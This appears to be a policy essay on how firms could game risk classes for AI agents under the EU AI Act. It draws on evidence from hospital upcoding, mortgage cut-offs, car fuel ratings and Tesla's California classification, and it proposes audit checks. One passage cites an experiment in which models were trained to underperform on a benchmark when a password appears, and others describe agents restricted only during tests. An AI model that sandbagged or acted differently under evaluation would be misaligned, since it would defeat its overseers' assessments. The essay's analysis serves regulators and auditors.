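According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the Commission had proposed that providers should no longer have to register systems they had judged exempt, but the negotiators kept the requirement and shortened the entry instead. A provider still has to describe the system's purpose and state which exception it relies on, but it no longer has to summarize its grounds for using that exception or list the countries where the system is available. Someone reading the database could therefore see that a company claims its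 recruitment agent does only preparatory work, but not why the company thinks so. A national authority can still ask for the full assessment.

The European Parliament and Council also clarified the definition of a safety component, tying part of it to the provider's intentions. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that a manufacturer uses only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count. The amendment kept the original Act's rule that a component also counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the manufacturer intended. An assessor can therefore apply that rule by investigating only what happens when the component fails.

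The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### What an assessor of agents could examine

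An assessor who didn't want to rely on the builder's account could inspect the agent's code or watch it work. Each kind of evidence would reveal something different about the invoice agent:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | The builder offers the agent for paying suppliers, with approval for large bills | Whether the approval step works, and what else customers use the agent for |
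| Orchestration code | A check that holds any payment above €1,000 until somebody approves it | Whether the clerk reads the bills, and permissions that somebody set elsewhere, such as at the bank |
| Observed behavior | How many bills the agent paid and how long the clerk took over each approval | What the agent would do in a situation that has not come up |

Orchestration code is the software around an AI model that passes information between the model, its tools and its users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried classifying agents from this code without running them. They scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents, as lower, middle or higher on each of five attributes.

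Two of the attributes concern impact, or what the agent can affect. An agent scores low on actions if it can only hold a conversation, in the middle if it has a fixed set of tools, and high if it can write and run any code. Its environment score depends on whether the developer has restricted its access to the internet and to the computer it runs on. The other three attributes concern oversight: whether the interactions between agents follow a fixed plan or can continue indefinitely, how often the software consults a person, and what records the user can see.

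Some of the information needed to classify a system is easy to find. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input has three values. With "always", the agent seeks a person's input after every step. With "terminate", it consults the user only about when to stop, and with "never", it doesn't wait for anyone. Cihon and colleagues gave seven of the ten applications the highest autonomy score on this attribute, and eight the highest score for actions.

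A setting can also mislead a reviewer. If one agent in an application talks to the user while several others work in the background without consulting anybody, a reviewer who finds the first agent's setting might conclude that a person is in control. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They think the answer may depend on which actions need approval. Their three-step scale does not record that, though it is the most important fact about the invoice agent.

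Code inspection costs less than running tests, and the agent cannot do damage during the assessment. An assessor can also do it before the product's release. But it cannot detect behavior that appears only in use, and it requires access to the code, which is easy to get for open-source software and much harder for a commercial product. Cihon and colleagues suggest comparing their scores with the results of running the same agents, but did not do so.

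Watching an agent shows only how it handles the situations that arise during the assessment, a problem similar to the one SAE International describes for cars. If no supplier sent a bill above €1,000 in that time, the assessor would not learn whether the agent asks for approval. A good assessment would therefore use the code to identify which situations to test, and the company's logs to check whether the clerk reviews bills before approving them.

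### How often assessors agree

If two competent assessors put the same agent in different classes, a company can look for the one who gives the better answer. Cihon and colleagues had three researchers score all ten applications and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agreed, and 0 means that they agreed no more often than they would by chance. Overall, kappa was 0.64. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement, 0.60 for the environment, 0.47 for the user's view of the system and 0.30 for actions. Cihon and colleagues suggest that actions were hard to score because developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, so the relevant code may be in several places.

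The low kappa for actions is worrying because that attribute is close to what an authority taxonomy has to measure. But it probably exaggerates the disagreement. When most cases belong to one class, raters will often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. The final scores put eight applications in the top class for actions and two in the middle. If the individual ratings had the same spread, two raters would agree by chance 68% of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that they agreed about 78% of the time overall. The same calculation for orchestration gives about 80%. Even so, roughly one pair of ratings in five would differ, in a research exercise where no developer stood to gain from a lower score. Ten applications are also too few for a precise figure on any attribute.

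A legal classification can leave the class of many systems unclear. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German nonprofit, sorted 106 AI systems used in business under the draft AI Act, before legislators had settled the final exceptions. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how many of the undecided systems belonged in that class. The study did not measure agreement between assessors, and the law has changed since.

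## Gaming at class boundaries in hospitals, lending and car making

A company gains from a lower class if a higher one would require it to pay for an audit, whereas a researcher scoring other people's software does not. The company also usually knows where the boundary is before anyone assesses its system. Economists have measured how people behave in that position, mainly by studying hospital bills, mortgages and cars. None of this evidence concerns AI agents, but it is simple to work out how the incentive would apply to them.

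### What a notch does to the invoice agent

Suppose that a firm must meet duties costing €15,000 a year if it sets a payment limit above €1,000, and that each extra euro on the limit saves it €20 a year in clerks' time, up to the limit it would choose without the rule. A firm that would choose €1,400 would save 400 × €20 = €8,000 a year by going above €1,000, which is less than the duties cost, so it does better to stay at €1,000. A firm that would choose €2,500 would save €30,000 a year, so it sets the higher limit and pays for the duties.

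More generally, let T be the boundary, C the yearly cost of crossing it, and v the value of each extra unit of authority. A builder whose preferred level is L gains v × (L − T) by crossing. Stopping at the boundary is better if this gain is smaller than C, which is true whenever L is above T but

L < T + C/v

For the invoice agent, T + C/v is 1,000 + 15,000/20 = €1,750, so no firm registers a limit between €1,000 and €1,750. Firms that wanted a limit in that range stop at €1,000. Firms that wanted a higher limit register the one they wanted, because they pay the full cost as soon as they cross €1,000. If 1,000 firms had preferred limits spread evenly between zero and €5,000, 150 would want a limit in the gap and would register exactly €1,000 instead.

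A real register would look messier because v, the yearly saving per euro of limit, differs between firms. A firm with few bills might save only €5 per euro, and would stay at €1,000 even if it wanted a limit of €3,900. A busy firm that saves €60 per euro would cross the line if it wanted any limit above €1,250. The gap above €1,000 would therefore contain a few firms, but the bunching at €1,000 would remain.

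None of those 150 firms has cheated. They responded as the legislators hoped, so bunching alone is not evidence of gaming.

Firms choose differently if gaming is cheap. Suppose a firm can register a limit of €1,000 and let its agent settle larger bills in instalments, which costs €3,000 a year in extra bookkeeping. This is now the best choice for every firm that wants a limit above €1,150, including those that want €5,000 and would otherwise have paid for the audit. Cheap gaming can therefore do the most damage far above the boundary, among the agents that legislators most wanted auditors to examine. A one-in-ten chance each year of a €150,000 fine would add an average of €15,000 a year to the cost of gaming, making the audit cheaper.

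### Hospitals and the price of a complication

Since 1984, Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, has paid hospitals a fixed fee for each admission. The fee depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), which the hospital assigns. Putting patients in better-paid groups is called upcoding.

A 1988 change to hospital payment codes gave economists a way to measure gaming. At the time, 190 of the 473 codes came in pairs, with two prices for the same diagnosis (Dafny and Dranove 2006, *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*). The top code covered patients who were over 69 or had complications, and the bottom code covered everyone else. Officials found that the older patients cost little more to treat than the younger ones, so they dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. On average, payments rose by 11.3% for the top codes and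 fell by 6.2% for the bottom codes. Without any change in the patients, recording a complication became worth about $550 more per admission.

Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, examined a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991 and found that hospitals moved patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, collecting an estimated $330–425 million extra a year. Hospitals recoded more where the gap between the prices of the two possible codes had widened more, and for-profit hospitals responded most strongly.

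Dafny also checked whether the patients or their treatment had changed. If hospitals had been treating sicker people, costs, lengths of stay, operations or days in intensive care should have risen in the affected diagnoses. They hardly rose, except in elective care, and hospitals did not admit more patients with the better-paid diagnoses. Most of the change was in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. According to *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary by NBER, the US economics research organization that issued the working paper, hospitals spent the extra income on patient care across all diagnoses.

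Before 1988, a hospital received the higher price for a 75-year-old whether or not anyone recorded her complications. Afterwards, it received that price only if somebody recorded them, so some of the new codes probably improved the records by describing complications that hospitals previously had no reason to report. Dafny and Dranove use "upcoding" for everything from careful documentation to manipulation of a patient's record. The Fiscal Times' *Incentives Spike Fee-for-Service Health Costs* (2012) reports that Medicare had expected some upcoding when it introduced the payment groups, because hospitals' earlier records were so poor.

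The most direct way to test accuracy is to code the cases again. For the Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), specialists recoded medical records from 239 hospitals and found that the hospitals had put 20.8% of cases in the wrong payment group. An auditor looking for gaming also has to check whether the errors raise payments more often than they lower them, because errors can also come from less skilled coding, which may be why smaller hospitals made more of them than larger ones. Recoding cannot catch a doctor who wrote down more than she saw, because the second coder works from the same record.

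In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner compared how hospitals with different owners coded pneumonia and other respiratory infections, where the best-paid code was worth about $2,000 more. Between 1989 and 1996, that code's share of cases rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed not-for-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that had converted to for-profit ownership. After 1996, amid lawsuits and bad publicity, the use of top codes fell significantly. Lawsuits would not normally make hospitals abandon more accurate record-keeping, so the fall is good evidence that some of the earlier coding was hard to defend. However, frightened hospitals may also have begun to under-report severe cases, and the figures cannot show how much of the fall came from each cause.

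Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016) point out in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* that honest records also cost money, because somebody has to find and document each complication. A later version of the study looked at a 2007 reform that required more detailed coding, and found that hospitals with electronic records afterwards documented relatively more of the top codes than other hospitals. This suggests that some hospitals had been leaving out conditions because recording them was too much work. But software that makes real complications easier to record presumably does the same for doubtful ones.

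Later research has mostly tried to estimate how much of the growth in severe cases comes from coding. Crespin et al. (2024), in *Upcoding linked to up to two thirds of growth in highest intensity*, used hospital discharges in five states from 2011 to 2019. Discharges in the most severe categories rose by 41%. After adjusting for patients, hospitals and length of stay, they estimated that the rise would have been 13% if coding had not changed. They accept that some of the difference may accurately reflect how ill the patients were.

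### Insurers and the cost of a uniform correction

Insurers have the same incentive in Medicare Advantage, in which private plans cover Medicare patients. The government pays a plan more for members with higher risk scores, which depend on the diagnoses that the plan reports. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimate that members' scores are 6–16% higher than they would be in traditional Medicare. This comparison accounts for the possibility that sicker people choose private plans, but it does not establish which score is right. Diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors and hospitals in traditional Medicare, so doctors there have little financial reason to record every condition.

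*Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* estimates how sick each plan's members really are from the plan's death rate, which an insurer cannot easily influence by coding. If members look much sicker on paper but do not die at a correspondingly higher rate, the difference probably comes from coding. On 2014 data, the method gives an average inflation of 8.4%, ranging from 3.4% to 12.7% among the eight largest insurers. Death rates are a crude measure of illness, since conditions such as arthritis are costly but seldom fatal.

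Medicare applies a correction for this inflation, but about 68% of members were in contracts that inflated their scores by more than the correction. A plan that inflates its scores by less than the correction loses money. Dafny and Dranove make the same complaint about hospitals. Medicare responded to hospital upcoding by holding down the yearly increase in every hospital's payments, so a hospital that had not upcoded lost as much as one that had.

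Competition adds to the pressure. Dafny and Dranove calculated each hospital's "room to upcode", the rise in its average payment weight if it moved every patient in a bottom code to the matching top code. The 1988 reform increased the median hospital's room from the equivalent of about 1% of Medicare revenue to about 6%. Between 1989 and 1992, independent hospitals with a lot of unused room were more likely to join for-profit systems, usually by handing their management to an outside company. A one-standard-deviation increase in room raised the probability of joining by 15%, from a base of 3.3%. The hospitals that joined then upcoded more than similar hospitals that stayed independent.

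The effect came mainly from the fifth of hospitals with the most room for gaming, and only 76 hospitals joined such systems in those years. But it did not appear before the reform or after 1992, when the federal government was cracking down on fraud. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a firm that classifies its agents honestly could face pressure from owners or consultants who see how much the firm could save by being less strict.

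### Mortgages on either side of 620

In the American mortgage market, a credit-score cut-off changed how carefully lenders screened borrowers on each side of it. Lenders rely on the FICO score, which uses credit history to rank borrowers by how likely they are to miss payments. Most scores are between 500 and 800, and 620 became a widely used cut-off.

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) examined more than a million securitized home loans from 2001 to 2006, which lenders had sold to be bundled into investments. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's finances, more than twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been very slightly safer. Instead, their two-year default rate was higher by 10–25% of the 5% average, or roughly half to one percentage point.

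Keys and colleagues argue that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620, so lenders expected to pass on the risk and checked those borrowers less carefully. They argue that borrowers gaming their scores doesn't explain the jump in defaults, because raising a score usually takes three to six months and the jump returned faster than that after Georgia and New Jersey repealed strict lending laws. Loans with full documentation had a cut-off at 600, and there were again about twice as many loans above the cut-off as below it. Defaults did not differ significantly between the two groups, presumably because the documents already contained most of what a careful lender would have discovered.

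Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, explain the same jump differently. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages, told lenders to use credit scores to decide how closely to examine applicants. Freddie Mac's 1995 letter asked for a basic review above 660, a comprehensive one from 620 to 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders checked less above the line because they were following this guidance.

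Bubb and Kaufman also show why such guidance can be sensible. Suppose that a detailed check costs c, as a share of the loan, and catches a future defaulter with probability s. If a fraction d of the applicants with a given score would default and repay nothing, the check saves d × s per applicant on average. It is worth doing only if d × s is greater than c, or in other words if

d > c/s

If the check costs 1% of the loan and catches half of the defaulters, the lender should check everyone whose risk of default is above 2%. About 1% of loans fail just above that line, because checks catch half of the bad borrowers, while about 2% fail just below it, where the lender doesn't check. Defaults therefore jump at the boundary even if the lender intends to keep every loan.

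With those numbers, the check would turn away only 1% of applicants, so the model alone does not explain why Keys and colleagues found twice as many loans above 620. Their focus on loans with little documentation may be part of the reason. Bubb and Kaufman point out that asking for documents is a form of checking. A borrower with a score of 619 might therefore have had to produce more documents, which would take the loan out of the group that Keys and colleagues counted.

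The two accounts make different predictions about loans that lenders kept. Using data that included those loans, Bubb and Kaufman found that the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and 660, but the share of loans sold did not. Keys and colleagues replied that this mixed up two markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, and that the cut-offs persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. This evidence makes Bubb and Kaufman's account more convincing, although it does not prove that selling loans had no effect on lenders' care.

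Either way, lenders examined borrowers less carefully on the favorable side of the line, and more of those loans failed. Something similar could happen with agents even if nobody games the rule. If an audit is required only above €1,000, a firm with a limit of exactly €1,000 may do little testing of its own, and its agent could make more mistakes than one with a slightly higher limit. Those mistakes might be acceptable if the rule avoids thousands of unnecessary audits. But a regulator who assumed that risk rises smoothly with the payment limit would be wrong about the agents nearest the boundary.

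### Cars just over the line

Car makers have to change a physical product, or at least its test result, to reach a better class. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) studied the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which applies to cars with poor fuel economy, and the fuel economy labels that new cars must carry. Both turn a continuous rating into steps. If a label rounds to whole miles per gallon, for example, a car rated at 22.4 gets a 22 and one rated at 22.5 gets a 23. The paper found that manufacturers adjusted ratings precisely enough to land just on the better side of such cutoffs.

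A car maker could gain the last tenth of a mile per gallon by fitting a lighter part or by preparing the test car more favorably, but only the lighter part would save customers fuel. Bunching looks the same in both cases, so an investigator would have to compare the ratings with the cars themselves or with their fuel use on the road.

Class boundaries can also encourage genuine improvements where they do less good. A maker has a strong reason to improve a car from 22.4 to 22.5, but the label gives it no reason to improve another from 21.6 to 22.4, which would save far more fuel. Similarly, a firm that has paid for its audit gets no further reward for reducing its invoice agent's limit from €10,000 to €5,000. This is one reason to let duties rise gradually.

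Manufacturers can also choose a different category for the whole vehicle. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, describe how Chrysler designed a small 2001 model to count as a "light truck" under US environmental rules, which were less demanding for light trucks than for passenger cars. They call such conduct "avoision" because it is somewhere between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Chrysler did change its design, but only in a feature that the rule used to tell cars from trucks. Unlike lowering an agent's payment limit, which reduces the harm the agent can do, making a car count as a truck does not make its exhaust cleaner.

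### Four moves, and how to recognize them

A builder can game a class boundary by changing what is being classified, describing it differently, splitting it into parts that each stay below the threshold, or changing the measurement. The table shows how each move would apply to the invoice agent and gives a check for gaming.

| Move | In the older fields | With the invoice agent | What an investigator could check |
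|---|---|---|---|
| Change the thing | Chrysler's light truck; a lighter part that lifts a car over a fuel economy line | Lower the limit to €1,000 | Whether the risk fell, or only the feature that the rule tests |
| Change the description | Upcoding by hospitals and insurers | Describe one click a day as a clerk's approval of every payment | Evidence the builder does not write, such as death rates for insurers or bank records for agents |
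| Split it | Discharging a patient and readmitting her, to collect two fees | Pay a €4,000 bill in four instalments | The total for each patient or supplier |
| Change the measurement | Preparing a test car more favorably than those on sale | Lower the limit only during the assessor's visit | Results from ordinary use, at times the builder cannot predict |

The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. Changing the description is the best documented, because the 1988 reform changed what hospitals were paid for a code and economists could compare hospitals' records with the care they gave. In the readmission example, paying by the admission creates the incentive, but none of these studies measured how often hospitals act on it. Dafny found that admissions did not rise with price, which offers some reassurance, but the reform gave hospitals no new reason to split a stay in two.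 For cars, the bunching could come from the first move, the last or both.

Cost probably explains much of the difference between industries. Chrysler had to design a vehicle around a definition, whereas a hospital could earn more by changing what it wrote about patients it was already treating. Dafny found that hospitals responded overwhelmingly by changing their records. Agents are more like the hospital case, because in an afternoon a developer can reword a description, divide one agent into two or change a setting before a test. Lowering the payment limit is just as quick, but the firm then gives up €20 a year for every euro it takes off the limit.

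## Gaming at class boundaries by builders of automated systems

California requires companies that carry paying passengers in autonomous cars to report their trips, collisions and stoppages to the state, but not companies whose cars only assist a human driver. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has to file these reports. Tesla calls its California service a "Robotaxi" but does not have to file them, because the state classifies its cars as driver assistance. A dispute over that classification began in 2020, before Tesla carried any paying passengers in the state.

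### Tesla's letters to the DMV

In 2020, Tesla was testing an unfinished version of its Full Self-Driving software with selected customers, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for autonomous cars, was pressing the company for details. In a November letter, Tesla listed things the software could not recognize or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. According to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous*, the company added in December that the software would still be at SAE Level 2, where the driver has to watch the road, after its full release. The Deep Dive, a financial news site, quotes a Tesla lawyer as saying that the company expected no changes that would make the system responsible for all of the driving. Meanwhile, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling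 investors that the technology would turn the company's cars into money-earning robotaxis.

The level determined what Tesla had to disclose. If the DMV had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to report every crash on public roads, even those that happened with a person driving, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). It would also have had to report disengagements, when the software fails or a driver has to step in. The electric-car news site Electrek reports that Tesla asked the DMV for an exemption from test reporting because the software needed constant supervision, and that the DMV agreed.

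The DMV checked Tesla's account by watching several demonstrations and consulting engineers at the University of California, Berkeley. At a demonstration in November 2020, DMV staff found that the car could not safely do all the driving itself, according to a letter from the agency's director, Steve Gordon, reported by TechStory. The agency concluded that the software was Level 2.

Gordon wrote that letter in January 2022, under pressure from a state senator, and promised to revisit the decision. Steven Shladover, one of the Berkeley engineers, then told the Los Angeles Times that his group had given the DMV technical advice, not legal advice, and that Tesla had made clear that its "design intent" was autonomous driving (*The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets*, 2022). Design intent determines a car's level in SAE's standard. Tesla later tried to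 keep Shladover and another critic away from a new demonstration because it considered them biased, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Gave FSD Beta Demo To California DMV*.

### A robotaxi service with a limousine company's permit

A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), regulates paid rides. Any company that runs a car service, including Waymo, needs its charter-party carrier permit. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, explains that an autonomous car company must get a DMV permit before it applies for the charter permit. The company also needs to join one of the CPUC's programs for autonomous services. Tesla has the charter permit but not all the permits it would need to carry paying passengers in autonomous cars.

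Tesla (2026) confirmed this to the CPUC in January, writing that every ride had a "safety driver" in the driver's seat using Level 2 software. In March, Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, corrected a podcast host who had mentioned taking a Tesla "robotaxi" in San Francisco. "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," she said, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Tsen explained that California counts cars as autonomous from Level 3 up. She also rejected the term "safety driver", as Gizmodo's *California Regulator Says Tesla’s ‘Robotaxis’ Are More Like a Limo* reports. A safety driver supervises an autonomous car during testing. The CPUC regards the person in a Tesla as an ordinary driver, like a chauffeur.

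Under California's rules, the class of these services depends on whether somebody has to supervise the driving continuously, not on whether people outside the car help. Tesla (2026) told the CPUC in February that it had run an autonomous service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, with remote operators in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla's Bay Area passengers ride with a driver, but they can also contact remote staff for help after an incident. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

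### What Waymo reports and Tesla does not

Waymo's quarterly reports cover the time, place and mileage of its trips, along with collisions and traffic citations in detail. Operators of autonomous cars must also report any collision within one day, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. Outsiders can calculate rates from the quarterly data. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* gives Waymo 7.1 collisions and 13 complaints per 100,000 completed trips in the last quarter of 2025. Nobody can calculate these rates for Tesla from CPUC reports.

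During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars sent more requests for confirmation than its remote staff could answer promptly. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area over 11 hours. The CPUC defines these as stops in which a car could not proceed without outside help, though Waymo said some had ordinary causes such as congestion. Tesla wrote that all its rides that day had finished without interruption. But a Tesla driver could have taken over at a dark traffic light and continued the ride even if the software had failed, so the two companies' statements do not show whose software coped better.

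Waymo proposed in October 2025 that companies offering rides in Level 2 cars should file the same quarterly reports. Tesla (2025) objected that this would confuse two different technologies, burden the CPUC with "voluminous data of little value" and discourage companies from using driver assistance that prevents crashes. It also argued that the CPUC had no authority to require the reports under its rules for autonomous cars. Tesla pointed out that the CPUC can already ask for data on a particular trip, and that a federal agency collects reports of serious crashes involving Level 2 cars.

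These alternatives would leave regulators without some of the information they need. A list of serious crashes doesn't give a crash rate unless the regulator also knows how far the cars drove, and officials can ask about a particular trip only if they already have reason to suspect a problem. Tesla is right, though, that some of Waymo's measures would not suit its service. Counting long stoppages would be of little use in assessing software when a driver can take over within seconds. Counting how often drivers had to take over might be more useful.

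Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Waymo wants Tesla to bear the same costs it does. It had claimed confidentiality for its own stoppage figures before choosing to release them. Waymo also wants the CPUC to require passengers' consent before a Level 2 ride and to stop companies from calling such services "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla supports telling passengers in advance and training drivers, but opposes a separate consent requirement. It says existing law already deals with misleading names. The CPUC's September proposal did not cover Level 2 reporting and left the proceeding open.

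### Did Tesla exploit the class?

Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, argued in an article for Stanford CIS (2021) that Tesla was testing an autonomous car without following California's law on such tests. The state's rules apply to technology with the capability to drive without a person's active control or monitoring. In his view, Full Self-Driving had this capability but could not yet use it safely, which was why Tesla told customers to supervise it. The argument has some force, because if a car had to drive safely by itself before it counted as autonomous, hardly any prototype would need a testing permit. Under SAE's standard, too, a test driver's presence does not lower a prototype's level.

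In Tesla's defense, the DMV checked the software and agreed with the company's classification. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the agency's later ruling that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, because cars with those features could not operate as autonomous vehicles. If the DMV is right, Tesla misled customers about software it had classified correctly for regulators. Tesla is suing to reverse the ruling.

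Tesla has also sought the autonomous class in Nevada, where it may run up to 5,000 fully autonomous cars in the Las Vegas area in its first year (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). Tesla therefore seems not to avoid the class everywhere, though it could still be avoiding California's version. New California DMV rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a maker can apply to deploy a light-duty autonomous vehicle (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Companies in the class also face stronger intervention. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars entered construction zones (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone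 incursions*, 2026).

The Level 2 class appears to be correct for the ride service, because a driver who can override the software at any moment really limits its authority, and Tesla pays to employ those drivers. Smith's argument is stronger for the earlier customer tests, because Tesla was then developing the software towards an autonomy that it promised to investors but disclaimed to the DMV.

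California's reporting boundary is badly placed on either view. Passengers in both services pay to ride in cars that software drives for much of the journey, and the CPUC has an interest in how well each combination of software and human help works. It may make sense for a Level 2 service to report different data, but its classification doesn't justify reporting almost none.

### Avoision under the EU AI Act

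The EU's AI Act gives companies a reason to try avoision, which means keeping to the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while the Act's highest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company can therefore save a lot by escaping the duties but risks far more by openly breaking the law. Yew and colleagues group avoision tactics by whether a company escapes the Act's scope, uses an exemption or gets into a category with lighter duties.

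A company could try to escape the Act's scope by adding what Yew and colleagues call a human veneer. The Act applies to machine-based systems with some autonomy, so a company might put a person between the software and its effects, then argue that the software only gives advice and has no real autonomy. The risk might hardly change, because people tend to rely too much on such advice. But the argument could easily fail in court, since the Act's definition of an AI system includes "recommendations" as an output. A company could also wrap its AI in conventional rule-based software and claim that the whole product is conventional.

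The exemptions cover scientific research and some open-source AI. A company might label commercial development as research, or release a model that is technically open but too expensive for anyone else to run. As a precedent, Yew and colleagues cite Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

A company could also change its product's category by calling it general-purpose. Many uses of AI in education are high-risk under the Act, and high-risk systems carry heavier duties than general-purpose models, so a company selling AI to schools might present it as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer might train a large model and use it to produce a smaller one that falls below this threshold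 but performs nearly as well. A customer that wants to avoid becoming a provider might change a system's behavior through written prompts instead of retraining it, and then argue that it had not substantially modified the system.

Yew and colleagues say that most of these moves are hypotheses. When they wrote in 2025, there was little documentation of companies avoiding the Act, so they relied mainly on precedents from other fields. Those precedents show that companies and governments make such moves, but not how often AI companies will. No court had interpreted the Act either, and they accept that some of the moves may prove implausible. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 have already made the general-purpose label less useful, because it does not by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class.

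### The same moves with AI agents

The table shows how this kind of gaming applies to agents. "Documented" means official records or measurements show it, "reported" means a source says it may be happening, and "predicted" means somebody has inferred it from the incentives or from another field.

| Move | Example with an agent | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a nominal approver | A clerk approves the whole day's payments with one click | Legal scholars argue that a professional reviewer can take medical software outside US device rules | Predicted |
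| Leave the purpose undeclared | A company sells a recruitment agent as a general office assistant | Yew and colleagues point to AI that companies call general-purpose and also offer for education | Reported for AI products; predicted for agents |
| Split the agent | Four agents with €1,000 limits each pay part of a €4,000 bill | Developers could spread a model's training across many devices to make the total computation hard to measure | Predicted |
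| Restrict it during tests | The builder gives the assessor a copy with a lower payment limit | Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions during tests | Documented for cars; predicted for agents |

Volkswagen needed a device to change how its engines ran during a test, but the builder of an agent might only need to change a configuration file. An autonomy certificate of the kind that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose would be vulnerable to such a change, because the developer supplies the copy that the issuer tests. A developer could also train the AI model itself to behave differently in tests. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude to change how well they did on a benchmark when a prompt contained a password. The experiment does not show that any developer has done this to get a lower class.

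Splitting an agent could be the cheapest move of all. Suppose that the audit rule applies to each agent separately. Let T be the limit above which an agent needs an audit, L the largest bill that the firm wants to pay without consent, and k the yearly cost of running one extra agent. The firm needs n agents, where n is L/T rounded up, and splitting costs less than the duties, C, if

(n − 1) × k < C

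With T at €1,000, C at €15,000 and k at €2,000, splitting costs less than the audit for up to eight agents, which together can pay a bill of €8,000. For larger bills, the audit is cheaper. But agents are software, and a copy may cost very little. If k falls to €100, the firm can use up to 150 agents for less than the cost of an audit. Together they can pay a bill of €150,000, so the rule would stop almost no firm that was willing to split.

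Engineers also have good reasons to divide an agent. If one agent reads suppliers' emails and another makes the payments, a fraudulent email may be less likely to trigger a payment, provided that the second agent checks each request independently. Dividing each bill between four identical agents that share instructions and a bank account does not reduce the risk. To distinguish the two cases, an assessor could look at the messages that the agents exchange and at who controls their passwords and budgets. If the agents work towards the same payment, the assessor should add their limits together.

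Splitting work between agents can also remove a human from the process without changing the agent's apparent class. If one agent requests each payment and another approves it, the records show two separate roles and an approval for every bill, and the paying agent can stay at level 4 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. To prevent this, a scheme that sorts agents by authority would have to require a human approver.

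### Telling gaming from a real reduction in authority

An agent has less authority if it can do fewer things, or cause less harm, without a person's consent. The assessor should therefore compare what the whole arrangement can do before and after the change, including through other agents and actions taken in instalments.

For the invoice agent, an auditor could arrange a test with one senior manager. The manager creates a purchase order for a fictitious supplier, and the auditor sends a matching bill for €4,000, payable to an account the auditor controls. The auditor then checks how much money arrives before anyone at the firm approves the payment. If the firm has really lowered its agent's limit to €1,000, nothing arrives, because the bill waits for a clerk. If one agent pays in instalments, or four agents split the bill, the whole €4,000 arrives.

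An agent put in a restricted test mode for an announced inspection would hold the bill, but it might pay the bill a month later. The auditor should therefore send the bill to the live system on a day the builder cannot predict. She should also find out where the limit is set, because a limit that the bank enforces is harder to lift quietly than one in the agent's own configuration file, which the firm could change as soon as she leaves.

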